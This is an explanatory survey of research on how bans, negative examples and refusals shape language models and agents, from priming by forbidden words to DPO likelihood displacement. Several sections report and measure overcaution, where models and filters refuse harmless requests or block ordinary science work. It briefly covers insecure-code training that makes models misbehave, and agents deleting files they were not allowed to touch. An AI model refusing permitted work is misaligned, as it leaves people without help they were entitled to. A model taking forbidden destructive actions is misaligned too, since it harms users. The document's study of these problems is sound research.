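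One of its options, the corrective mode, is designed for failures. The model reads up to five failed runs from similar tasks and, if possible, one successful run. It looks for the decisions that led to the failures and writes rules of the form "do not do X because Y". Where it helps, the model adds what the successful run did at the same point, so that the agent has a contrast and something to do instead. If there are no failed runs, the model writes nothing.

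The clearest evidence for discarding the advice comes from a test that changed only whether the agent stored it. With the Llama model, the agent succeeded on 54.7 percent of ALFWorld tasks when it discarded the advice and 26.7 percent when it kept it, slightly worse than with no memory. With the stronger Qwen model, the gap was much smaller, at 96.0 percent against 92.7 percent. Discarding the advice also worked better on WebShop with both models.

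Stored rules weren't always worse, though. On ALFWorld, with two of the three models, agents that kept only rules scored slightly higher than agents that kept only records (42.7 to 41.6 percent, and 84.7 to 84.4). With the third model, Gemma, agents that kept both scored highest on ScienceWorld, at 56.3 percent compared with 54.1 for Anti-Persistence, but that lead is well within the variation between runs. Gemma also did better on WebShop with both than with records alone, so the combination may suit some models.

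These results fit the idea that errors lead to more errors, but they don't prove that this is why stored rules did worse. Wang and colleagues found that faulty rules were associated with earlier faulty rules, which could also happen if a model tends to make the same mistake. Discarding advice doesn't fully remove its influence, because the records still contain what the agent did while following it.

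The results also give little evidence of how much the avoidance rules contributed. The agents chose the corrective mode for only 14 to 29 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. When Wang and colleagues made the Qwen agent use a single mode throughout, it did best on ALFWorld by drawing up a plan from successful runs and best on WebShop by copying patterns from them. Choosing a mode for each task worked better than using either one throughout.

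### Keeping the rules that work

Another approach is to store rules and remove the ones that don't help. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents*, give each stored lesson a score of

(s + 1) / (u + 2),

where u is the number of times the agent has used it and s is the number of those runs that succeeded. A new lesson starts at 0.5. If an agent has used one in eight runs and succeeded in six, its score is 7/10. The system favours lessons with high scores and deletes those that have had a fair trial and still score badly.

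Some of these lessons come from failures. In one WebShop run, the agent tried to buy a product from a page that only displayed information, and it got the same error repeatedly until it ran out of steps. The useful lesson is to return to the main product page before buying. This gives the agent an action to take, which "do not buy from this page" alone does not.

With this system, success on ALFWorld rose from 75.4 to 96.3 percent, and the average WebShop score rose from 45.1 to 61.3. These figures are somewhat favorable because they come from the best round on each benchmark; after the first round, they were 86.6 percent and 51.0. Still, they show that stored lessons can help a great deal if something keeps checking them. But Wang and colleagues found that AutoRefine, an earlier system that prunes its stored knowledge, beat plain stored rules in only one of the six settings they compared.

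A wrong lesson can also score well on these measures. If the agent has stored "leave recent files alone" and most of the user's temporary files are old, nearly all of its runs will succeed, and the rule will get a high score even though it did nothing to help.

Zhu and colleagues also tested Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes down what went wrong. It scored 69.0 on WebShop, higher than their own system, but solved 64.9 percent of tasks on ALFWorld, fewer than an agent with no lessons. Wang and colleagues found that Reflexion helped on ALFWorld with all three models they tested, so the benefit of written reflections seems to depend heavily on the model and the set-up.

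### Remembering a refusal

These experiments support treating a failure differently from a refusal. Negative labels worked best when the features were clear and there were many examples, or when a program ensured that the final rule was consistent with them. Lessons from failures worked best when the agent saw them during a similar failure, or wrote them for one task and then discarded them. Permanent rules were riskier unless the system kept checking whether they helped.

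However, the agents in these tests were trying to complete tasks, and the main scores didn't count forbidden acts. An agent can read advice about searching after a search has failed, but it needs to see a prohibition on deleting a colleague's file before it deletes the file. The agent's next action therefore has to trigger the check for prohibitions, so a program should look for relevant refusals before every deletion.

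The agent should also keep what the user said separate from what it inferred. If the user refused `team.tmp` without giving a reason, the agent can store that refusal next to the approval of `cache.tmp`. The pair shows that the owner made the difference, so the agent can work out the rule again when needed. If the user said "never delete anything that belongs to somebody else", the agent can keep that rule for later tasks. A program can check each file's owner before the agent deletes it, much as the logic program checked rules against the labels. The agent then doesn't have to rely on a permanent warning in its context, which could prompt the forbidden act or make the agent avoid files it is allowed to delete.

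## How forbidden examples can prompt what they forbid

A language model writes by predicting which word or part of a word is likely to come next, given all the text so far. If a user writes "do not mention Paris", that text now includes "Paris", and a word that has just appeared is usually more likely to appear again. This is *priming*, in which content becomes more likely because it, or something related, appeared earlier. For the instruction to make "Paris" less likely overall, the words "do not" have to lower its probability by more than the name raises it.

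Suppose naming a word multiplies the odds that the model will use it by 5, and "do not" divides them by 20. Together they divide the odds by 4. If the model would have used the word 90 percent of the time without the instruction, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 2.25 to 1, and it still uses the word 69 percent of the time. The ban fails more often than it works, but it still helps. It would backfire only if "do not" divided the odds by less than 5. An experimenter can tell a weak ban from one that backfires only by testing the same request with and without the ban.

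### Weak bans and bans that backfire

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) made this comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The experiment used 2,500 prompts that each call for one particular word, such as "The capital of France is". Rana measured how likely the model was to give that word when nothing forbade it, then told the model not to use it and collected 16 answers to each prompt.

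| Probability of the word without the ban | Prompts | Answers that contained it despite the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 20–40% | 165 | 14.1% |
| 40–60% | 146 | 21.4% |
| 60–80% | 282 | 21.9% |
| 80% or more | 903 | 43.9% |

The ban failed most often when the model had been almost certain to use the word anyway.

Rana then looked at the answer the model gives to each prompt when it always picks the most probable continuation. For 624 of the prompts, that answer contained the forbidden word. In 27 percent of these failures, the ban had raised the word's probability. In another 40 percent, it had lowered the probability by more than ten percentage points, but not by enough to keep the word out, and in the rest it had made little difference. So priming does occur, but most failures came from bans that were too weak.

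The ban also raised the word's probability in 13 percent of the successes, or about 240 prompts, compared with 170 among the failures. Altogether, it raised the probability on about one prompt in six, and on most of those the model still chose a different word.

When the model failed on a word it had been unlikely to use, the ban had typically backfired. Only 62 of the 1,004 prompts in the first row failed, but in those the ban had raised the word's probability by an average of 41 percentage points. Rana points out that the way failures are defined accounts for some of this increase, because an answer counts as a failure only if the word ended up probable.

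Rana measured how much the model drew on each part of the instruction when choosing its answer. It drew more on the forbidden word than on "do not" in 90 percent of failures, but also in 93 percent of successes, so this imbalance does not explain the failures. Failures and successes differed only in the last few of the model's 28 layers, the successive stages of its calculation. In those layers, some components pushed towards the forbidden word and others pushed against it. The push towards the word was stronger in failures than in successes, and the push against it was weaker.

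The task made the ban hard to follow, because the model had to answer in one word and the forbidden word was usually the only good answer. Answering "Paris" anyway broke the ban but followed the instruction to answer the question.

### When the model has other words to choose from

Bans work much better when there are other ways to do the task. In the party game Taboo, a player gets others to guess a word by describing it without using certain related words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave 194 Italian Taboo cards to two open models. Gemma 3 4B followed the rules on 34.0 percent of the cards when the prompt didn't mention the forbidden words, and on 91.2 percent when the prompt listed them.

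The other model, gpt-oss-20b, improved from 24.7 to 72.2 percent when it answered immediately, and reached 97.4 percent when it could reason first. People kept to the rules in 82.1 percent of 39 spontaneous card descriptions. If priming had been stronger than the ban, listing the forbidden words would have made the models use them more often.

Candussio and colleagues also tried blocking the words with a program that sets their probability to zero while the model writes. This raised Gemma's compliance to 98.5 percent and seemed to improve the descriptions. People guessed the target from 38 percent of the descriptions written under blocking, but only 23 percent of those written by models given the list. Candussio and colleagues suspect that a model that knows about the ban becomes too cautious and gives vague descriptions. Only eight people guessed, so the difference in guessing is less certain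 than the gain in compliance.

### The white bear

In a well-known 1987 study, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues reported that telling people not to think of a white bear could make the thought more persistent. Two studies looked for a similar effect in language models.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine open models on 5,000 prompts. Each prompt introduced a topic, told the model not to mention a certain word, and then added up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) of other text. In most of the models, the forbidden word was more probable soon after the ban than after the longest stretches of added text. The effect was strongest when the added text was about the topic and weakest when it repeated earlier text. GPT-OSS-20B showed little of this effect, or even the reverse.

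Mann and colleagues call this "ironic rebound", but their main measure compares each prompt with similar prompts that have more text after the same ban. A word tends to be more probable shortly after it appears, whether or not anyone has forbidden it, so the measure can't show that the ban itself made the word more probable. Some of the models, such as GPT-2 Small, also had no training in following instructions, so "do not mention the Eiffel" affects them mainly because it contains the word "Eiffel".

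Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) included the missing comparison in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. They tested 17 concepts on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A prompt might only ask for a description of an arctic environment, or it might add that the description should include a white bear or should not mention one. They trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from a model's internal activity while it processed the prompt.

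Ramnauth and Scassellati found that a forbidden concept was much easier to detect than one the prompt never mentioned, but generally harder to detect than one the prompt asked for. The strong version of the white bear effect predicts that the forbidden concept will be the easiest to detect. They didn't consistently find that, although a few parts of the models responded more to forbidden concepts than to requested ones.

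It isn't surprising that a model's internal activity reflects a concept that is in its prompt, since the model has to process the prompt to obey it. What the model writes matters more to a user. Llama-3.1-8B used the concept's name in 48.3 percent of outputs when asked to include it, in 10.0 percent when the prompt didn't mention it, and in none when the prompt forbade it. (Ramnauth and Scassellati also write that they excluded forbidden mentions from their analyses of banned concepts, so the zero may be partly due to that.)

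Outputs written under a ban were still slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than outputs from prompts that didn't mention it. When told not to mention self-harm, for instance, models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. The effect was just as large when the ban only described the concept, as in "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". Rana suggests replacing the forbidden word with a description or a broader category, but this result gives some reason to doubt that a description removes the concept's influence.

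### Examples that affect an unrelated task

Examples can also influence a model when no instruction refers to them. In *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, Abram (2026) asked three Claude models to choose 20 historical or fictional guests for a dinner party. In nine of the ten conditions, the prompt first showed five answers to the instruction "Think about a number." The answers were arbitrary numbers such as 284 in one condition, and codes used by white supremacists and other extremists in another. The tenth condition had no examples. Abram ran each condition 100 times.

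Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, chose much the same kinds of guest every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose more dictators, criminals and similar figures after the extremist codes, and in a few runs it invited only Nazi leaders. It also chose somewhat more such figures after lucky numbers. When the examples were nonsense words, it wrote more nonsense instead of choosing guests in about 40 percent of its answers. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the three, also shifted, but only a quarter to half as much as Sonnet.

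Abram's results show that a model can pick up the theme or format of examples unrelated to its task. Abram also concludes that a model needs rich cultural associations before such numbers can affect it, but three models are too few to establish this, and the most capable one was not the most affected. None of the prompts told the model to avoid anything, so the results don't show how much a clear label would have reduced the effect. An agent whose context holds a long list of its past misdeeds is in a similar position, except that its examples are labeled.

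### Warnings in training data

A warning may do much less to prevent harm when a developer trains a model on forbidden content than when the model reads that content in its prompt.

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) trained copies of Llama-3.2-3B on datasets that treated insecure code in different ways and all included ordinary, secure code. Enkhbayar then asked the models for programs that could easily contain a security flaw, such as database queries.

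| What the model trained on | Outputs with insecure code |
|---|---|
| No further training | 16.7% |
| Insecure code, presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code, marked "do not use" | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of security flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references to flaws, as in news or fiction | 23.3% |
| Only secure code | 10.0% |

The model trained on code marked with a warning wrote insecure code almost as often as the one trained on unmarked code. It also copied the warning into every output. A programmer would at least see the warning, but an agent that runs the code automatically would gain nothing from it.

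Enkhbayar doesn't state how many outputs the percentages are based on, though all six fit 30 outputs per row. If so, the marked and unmarked conditions differed by only two outputs, and the experiment can't rule out that the warning lowered the true rate by as much as 27 percentage points. The differences between the bottom three rows and the untrained model could also be due to chance, but the rise from 16.7 to 76.7 percent is too large to be. Still, the experiment covers one small model and one kind of content, and larger models might make better use of a warning.

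The result makes sense given how this kind of training works. The developer takes a text made of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, and adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −w Σ log P(xₜ | all the tokens before xₜ),

where w is normally 1. Reducing the loss makes each token in the text more probable after the ones before it. That includes the tokens of the insecure code. The warning adds a few tokens to the sum, but it doesn't change w. The model therefore learns that a request for a database query leads to "do not use", and that "do not use" leads to insecure code.

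To discourage the code, the developer has to change how training treats it. Setting w to 0 for the code would let the model read it without learning to write it. A negative w would make the code less probable. Preference training also penalizes the worse of two answers relative to the better one. But lowering the probability of bad code doesn't teach a model to write good code, just as bad runs alone weren't enough to train a policy. A developer could instead show the insecure code with w at 0, followed by a corrected version with w at 1. The model would then see something close to a near miss, but would learn to write only the corrected version.

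In another kind of training, text placed before bad examples does limit their effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Training on insecure code can make a model behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, but these models very rarely did so under ordinary instructions. They had still learned the behaviour, since telling them "You are evil" easily brought it out, and even "You write secure code" had some effect.

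A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the more strongly an instruction brings out the bad behaviour before training, the less of it remains after training with that instruction.

The instruction probably worked because the developer supplied it during training and could leave it out afterwards. The models learned to behave badly when told to be evil, and users rarely tell them that. Enkhbayar's model learned to write the warning itself, so it created the context that insecure code usually followed.

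### Stating the wanted behaviour instead

Developers often hear that they should tell a model what to do, not what to avoid. For formatting, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, suggests asking for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" instead of forbidding Markdown. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* similarly recommends positive examples of the desired voice over "Don't do this" instructions.

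Google's *Prompt design strategies* also states that examples to follow work better than examples to avoid. In its illustration of an example to avoid, the line "Don't end haikus with a question" appears directly above a haiku that ends with a question. Nothing marks the haiku as a mistake, so a model could reasonably take it as a sample to imitate.

Both companies still use some prohibitions. Anthropic's guide to best practices includes a sample prompt that contains both "DO NOT" and "NEVER". In the guide, Anthropic also advises developers to explain the reason for a ban. For example, a developer who bans ellipses can explain that a speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. Google Cloud's *prompt design strategies* has a template with a place for dos and don'ts. According to *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), about 31 percent of the prompts in a large collection taken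 from software contain at least one negative instruction.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested how much the wording matters by giving models the same requirement in positive and negative forms and checking the answers with a program. For a length of eight words, the positive form was "Answer using exactly eight words", and one negative form was "Avoid using any number of words other than eight". These are the shares of answers that met each requirement.

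| Requirement | Models | Positive wording | "Do not" wording | "Avoid" wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact number of words | 11 | 49.5% | 39.0% | 28.9% |
| A given keyword exactly once | 6 | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| Data in JSON format, with the right fields and nothing else | 6 | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

Positive wording was clearly better for the first two requirements and worse for the third. Priming doesn't explain this pattern, because the negative wording for keywords made models less likely to use a word that the instruction named and the user wanted. Models left out the required word in 58.9 percent of answers with the "avoid" wording, compared with 22.8 percent with the positive wording (these two figures include a seventh model).

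Negation did not cause all of the loss. In a further test with nine models, the original positive instruction about length succeeded 54.9 percent of the time. A positive version with the number at the end of the sentence succeeded only 36.7 percent of the time, close to the 33.8 percent for the "avoid" version. "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words" did as well as the plain positive form. A developer who rewrites a ban as a positive instruction should therefore test the new version, because a clumsy positive sentence may be no better.

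Wording also can't remove a model's tendency to do what it usually does. *Semantic Gravity Wells* found this tendency with single words, and *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found something similar in programming, where models followed constraints that went against their usual way of writing code 9.3 percentage points less often than other constraints. The paper suggests replacing "do not use Y" with explicit steps for using an alternative, but didn't test this directly.

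Anthropic replaced several prohibitions in the instructions for its programming agent, Claude Code. The old instructions included a rule never to write long blocks of comments, while the new ones ask for code "that reads like the surrounding code". Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80 percent of the agent's standing instructions for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. This shows that capable models can do without many old rules, but not that positive wording kept the results steady, since most of the text was deleted rather than reworded. Coding tests may also miss a rare forbidden act.

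A positive instruction to an agent also has to exclude some actions. "Delete the user's temporary files" leaves unclear whether the agent may delete a colleague's temporary files too. "Delete only temporary files that the user owns" rules that out without describing the forbidden deletion. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) prepares training data for robots by linking each negative instruction to both the actions that would satisfy it and the one action it excludes.

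Some prohibitions, such as a ban on deleting one particular file, are hard to state positively. Naming the file may slightly raise the chance that the agent does something with it, but the Taboo results suggest that this harm is usually much smaller than the benefit of the ban. A program that blocks the deletion, like the one that blocked words in Taboo, protects the file even if the agent disobeys the ban.

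## How avoidance spreads to permitted behaviour

A model that obeys every ban can still be a poor assistant if it also avoids permitted things that resemble the banned ones. This *over-avoidance* means the model has drawn the boundary of what is forbidden too wide. In chatbots, it usually takes the form of *over-refusal*, where the model refuses a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one.

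Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse 1,000 requests for help with killing somebody and to answer 1,000 requests about cooking, travel and tax. The word "kill" appears in all of the forbidden requests and none of the permitted ones. The rule "refuse anything that contains 'kill'" therefore fits all 2,000 examples as well as the rule the developer intended. A model that relies on the word will also refuse to tell a programmer how to kill (stop) a running Python process.

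To correct the mistake, the learner needs a near hit, as in the folder example, rather than more forbidden requests of the same kind. Here, a near hit is a harmless request that contains "kill". But a language model doesn't discard rules the way candidate elimination does, so it may need many near hits before its behaviour changes.

### Testing with harmless look-alikes

The Python question comes from *XSTest* by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), a test with 250 safe prompts of ten kinds, including figures of speech, video games and historical events. Small edits turn these into 200 unsafe prompts, so the question about killing a process has a counterpart about killing a person. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

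The models that Röttger and colleagues tested are long out of date, but the different ways they misjudged which prompts to refuse are still instructive. With its original standing instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6 percent. Without those instructions, it fully refused 14 percent and partly refused 15.6 percent. A small Mistral model refused almost none of the safe prompts but complied with some of the most unsafe ones. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4 percent of the safe prompts and all but one of the unsafe ones.

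Röttger and colleagues attribute the wrongful refusals to models being too sensitive to particular words, but that may not be the whole explanation. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that put an alarming phrase in a safe setting, such as a video game, even though most of its replies mentioned the setting. It seems to have detected what made the requests harmless but given it too little weight.

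*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) scaled the idea up to 80,000 prompts. One language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each into five harmless ones, and three other models voted on whether the rewrites were harmless. The collection also has 600 harmful prompts and a hard set of about 1,000 harmless prompts that at least three leading models had refused. That selection inflates refusal rates on the hard set. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8 percent of the hard prompts, compared with 73 percent of the full collection.

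Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89, so most developers had moved the boundary without getting much better at separating the two. Refusals of the hard harmless prompts fell from 57.4 to 12.7 percent over successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the last version refused only 62 percent of the harmful prompts.

Instructions and examples in the prompt had similar effects. When Cui and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo to be both helpful and safe, its refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 on harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20 and 10 points, respectively. They also tested several defences against attempts to trick a model into giving harmful help. The one that put demonstrations in the prompt produced the most refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

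### Over-refusal in 2026

The best models now hardly ever refuse clearly harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results for harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Developers can use the models through an API without standing instructions, while the claude.ai website adds its own.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmful requests helped, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Harmful requests helped, claude.ai |
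|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 5.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 3.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

On the API, Fable 5.1 refused harmless requests least often and helped with harmful ones most often. Most of its gap with Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case it declined to give a dose for an injection, then described in detail how to make injecting safer. Anthropic graded such answers strictly, and some people would call this answer good advice.

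On claude.ai, the standing instructions reduced harmful help by almost five percentage points and raised wrongful refusals by only a third of a point. Fable 5.1 also did better than Opus 5 on both measures on claude.ai, so its boundary was more accurate, not just stricter or looser.

These figures exclude the separate filters that Anthropic runs alongside the model, which can refuse far more. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, evaluators found that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents. It flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and handed them to an older model. The testing company Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

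Anthropic has since narrowed some of these filters. In August 2026 it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent while still barring work such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. For cybersecurity, Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in a program's source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers search compiled programs more often than defenders do. The filter can't observe the user's purpose, so it relies on the form of the program instead, and Anthropic has chosen a boundary that it acknowledges will block some innocent work.

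When Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests in its programming tool, the newer Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also wrongly refused more harmless ones.

### What one rate leaves out

Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. A model that refuses all the harmful requests and no others has a refusal rate of 50 percent, and so does a model that refuses half of each kind.

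Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, built a test that keeps the two kinds of request apart. It has 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions. The benign version might concern an ordinary human protein, the borderline version a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the "dual-use" version a bacterial toxin. The 19 models refused anywhere from under 1 percent to about 95 percent of the same prompts. To measure how well a model tells the versions apart, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J:

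J = share of dual-use requests refused − share of benign requests refused.

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching dual-use requests.

J alone doesn't show where the boundary is either. A model that refuses every dual-use request and half of the benign ones scores 0.5, and so does one that refuses half of the dual-use requests and no benign ones. J also treats refusing a dual-use request as correct. The dual-use prompts in this test had a legitimate research purpose, so someone who thinks scientists should get help with them would read a high score as over-refusal.

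Alongside their main test, Weidener and colleagues ran 15 prompts openly aimed at causing harm. Seven models refused these every time, while three refused only one attempt in 75. A low refusal rate on the main test therefore suggests that a model can tell harmful requests from acceptable ones only if it also refused the openly harmful prompts. Counting refusals also misses partial answers. Nine of 18 leading models often partly helped with dual-use requests while hedging or leaving parts out.

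### What each mistake costs

The best place for the boundary depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage each could do. For example, a service might receive 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and have a choice of two filters.

| Filter | Harmful requests it refuses | Harmless requests it refuses | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
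| Strict | 99% | 5% | 1 | 4,995 |
| Loose | 90% | 1% | 10 | 999 |

The strict filter has the higher J, 0.94 compared with 0.89, but it blocks 444 more harmless requests for every additional harmful one it stops. That could easily be worthwhile if the harmful requests concern biological weapons, but clearly not if they are only for rude poems.

Wrongful refusals are especially harmful in agents because, as Weidener and colleagues point out, one refusal can end a multi-step task. If an agent wrongly refuses one harmless step in 100, independently at each step, it will finish only 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, of its 100-step tasks. An agent that draws the boundary of what is forbidden too narrowly may finish all of them, but a single forbidden deletion along the way can harm the user more than the unfinished tasks would have.

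### Training on harmless look-alikes

The obvious remedy is to add the missing near hits to the training data. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides 16,000 generated requests that look harmful but aren't. One AI agent tries to write a harmless request meant to trigger a refusal, and another judges whether it is actually unsafe. The system keeps the request only if at least one of several models refuses it and a final check finds it harmless.

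The answers in the training data distinguish the safe reading of the request from the unsafe one, address the safe one in detail, and explain what would be wrong with the other.

Zhang and colleagues trained several models on about 12,000 ordinary examples, with or without 1,300 from FalseReject. The results below are for Llama-3 8B, tested on harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and harmless ones from OR-Bench's hard set and FalseReject's own test set.

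| Training data | Harmful requests fully answered | OR-Bench requests refused | FalseReject requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 5.3% | 55.4% | 42.6% |
| The same, plus FalseReject | 4.4% | 35.3% | 1.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.1% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| The same, plus FalseReject | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |

For the model trained on general instructions, wrongful refusals fell sharply and harmful compliance didn't rise. The improvement was much smaller on OR-Bench than on FalseReject's own test, whose requests came from the same process as the training examples. A model can learn to recognize one style of harmless request that looks harmful and still refuse another.

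The reasoning model started with the opposite problem of answering nearly everything. Adding harmless requests made it far less likely to help with harmful ones, probably because the answers in FalseReject also discuss what would be unsafe.

The scoring makes this approach look better than it is, because Zhang and colleagues count a safe partial answer as a success for both harmful and harmless requests. A model that answered every question cautiously and incompletely could score 100 percent on both. The training examples teach this kind of caution. A cautious answer is better than a refusal, but someone who asks how to gut a fish doesn't need a discussion of the unsafe ways to read the question.

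### Learning from a better and a worse answer

FalseReject gives the model only answers to imitate. Developers can also use *preference pairs*, which give it a better and a worse answer to the same request. For the question about the Python process, the better answer explains how to stop the program and the worse one refuses, while for the question about killing a person, the refusal is the better answer. Together, the pairs mark the boundary between the two requests.

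A common way to train on such pairs is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. If x is the request, y⁺ the better answer and y⁻ the worse one, training reduces

loss = −log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log (π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] ).

Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, usually the same model before this training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much the difference counts. The loss falls when the ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse one's increases relative to the same ratio under the reference model.

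The formula contains only the gap between the two answers, so the loss can fall even when the better answer becomes less probable. Suppose the model starts by giving the better answer 60 percent of the time, the worse one 30 percent, and something else 10 percent. After training, the figures are 10, 1 and 89 percent. The better answer has gone from twice as probable as the worse one to ten times as probable. With β = 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.62, which counts as an improvement even though the model now usually gives an answer that nobody chose.

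### When both answers lose probability

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. They produced it by training a model on a single prompt to prefer one word over another as its answer. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The probabilities below are averages over ten such prompts, before training and at the lowest point during it.

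| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of the preferred word | Opposing words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |

Training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes". Razin and colleagues trace this to the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent words inside the model. Training raises the probability of a third word, compared with other such words, in proportion to

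w · (w⁺ − w⁻),

where w, w⁺ and w⁻ are the vectors for the third word, the preferred word and the rejected word. As a simplified picture, imagine a single scale of agreement with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so training pushes towards agreement and "Yes" gains.

Displacement is often harmless. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99 to 3 percent, but the gains in probability they highlight were for variants such as lower-case "yes".

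"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" reports an experiment in which training models to refuse unsafe requests made them refuse less often. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and refusals were marked as better than compliance. The models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70 percent of the requests both answers were refusals, and a separate program picked the better one. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests had fallen from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. Refusal rates on new requests fell by similar amounts.

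The two answers in each pair were very similar, but most pairs weren't near misses, because both answers were on the same side of the boundary. The label marked one refusal as worse than the other, although the developer wanted more of both. Pairs in which both answers complied caused the same drop.

### Choosing pairs that are close but not too close

A true near miss would be a pair of answers that differ only in what makes one of them wrong. For example, "I'll delete your temporary files" and "I'll delete all temporary files" differ by one word, but the second could also mean deleting a colleague's work. Such a pair isolates the right feature, but the theory of likelihood displacement gives some reason for concern, because the model may represent the two answers in nearly the same way.

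The number of changed words is a poor guide to this risk. Pal and colleagues suggested in 2024 that pairs with few edits cause displacement. Razin and colleagues tested this by training models on sets of 512 pairs with different degrees of editing, and the better answers became more probable in nearly all cases. The pairs came from a general collection of chatbot answers, so the test is weak evidence about deliberately written near misses.

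A better predictor was the similarity of the answers inside the model:

score = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺.

H⁺ is the sum of the internal vectors from which the model predicts each token of the better answer, and H⁻ is the same sum for the worse answer. The better answers lost more probability in sets whose pairs had higher scores. In the refusal data, pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to score lower than pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers.

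When Razin and colleagues adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores, training raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but when they kept more, refusals fell again. Discarding 85 percent of the pairs would waste a lot of work if people had written them by hand.

A developer who wants to keep a near miss with a high score can instead add −λ log π(y⁺|x) to the loss, where λ is a positive weight. This directly rewards the model for making the better answer more probable. In the refusal experiment, such a term prevented the drop, though filtering raised refusals further. The developer can also use the pair to train a reward model, as *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* did with similar pairs. A reward model scores each answer separately, so lowering the score of "I'll delete all temporary files" doesn't shift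 probability to a third answer.
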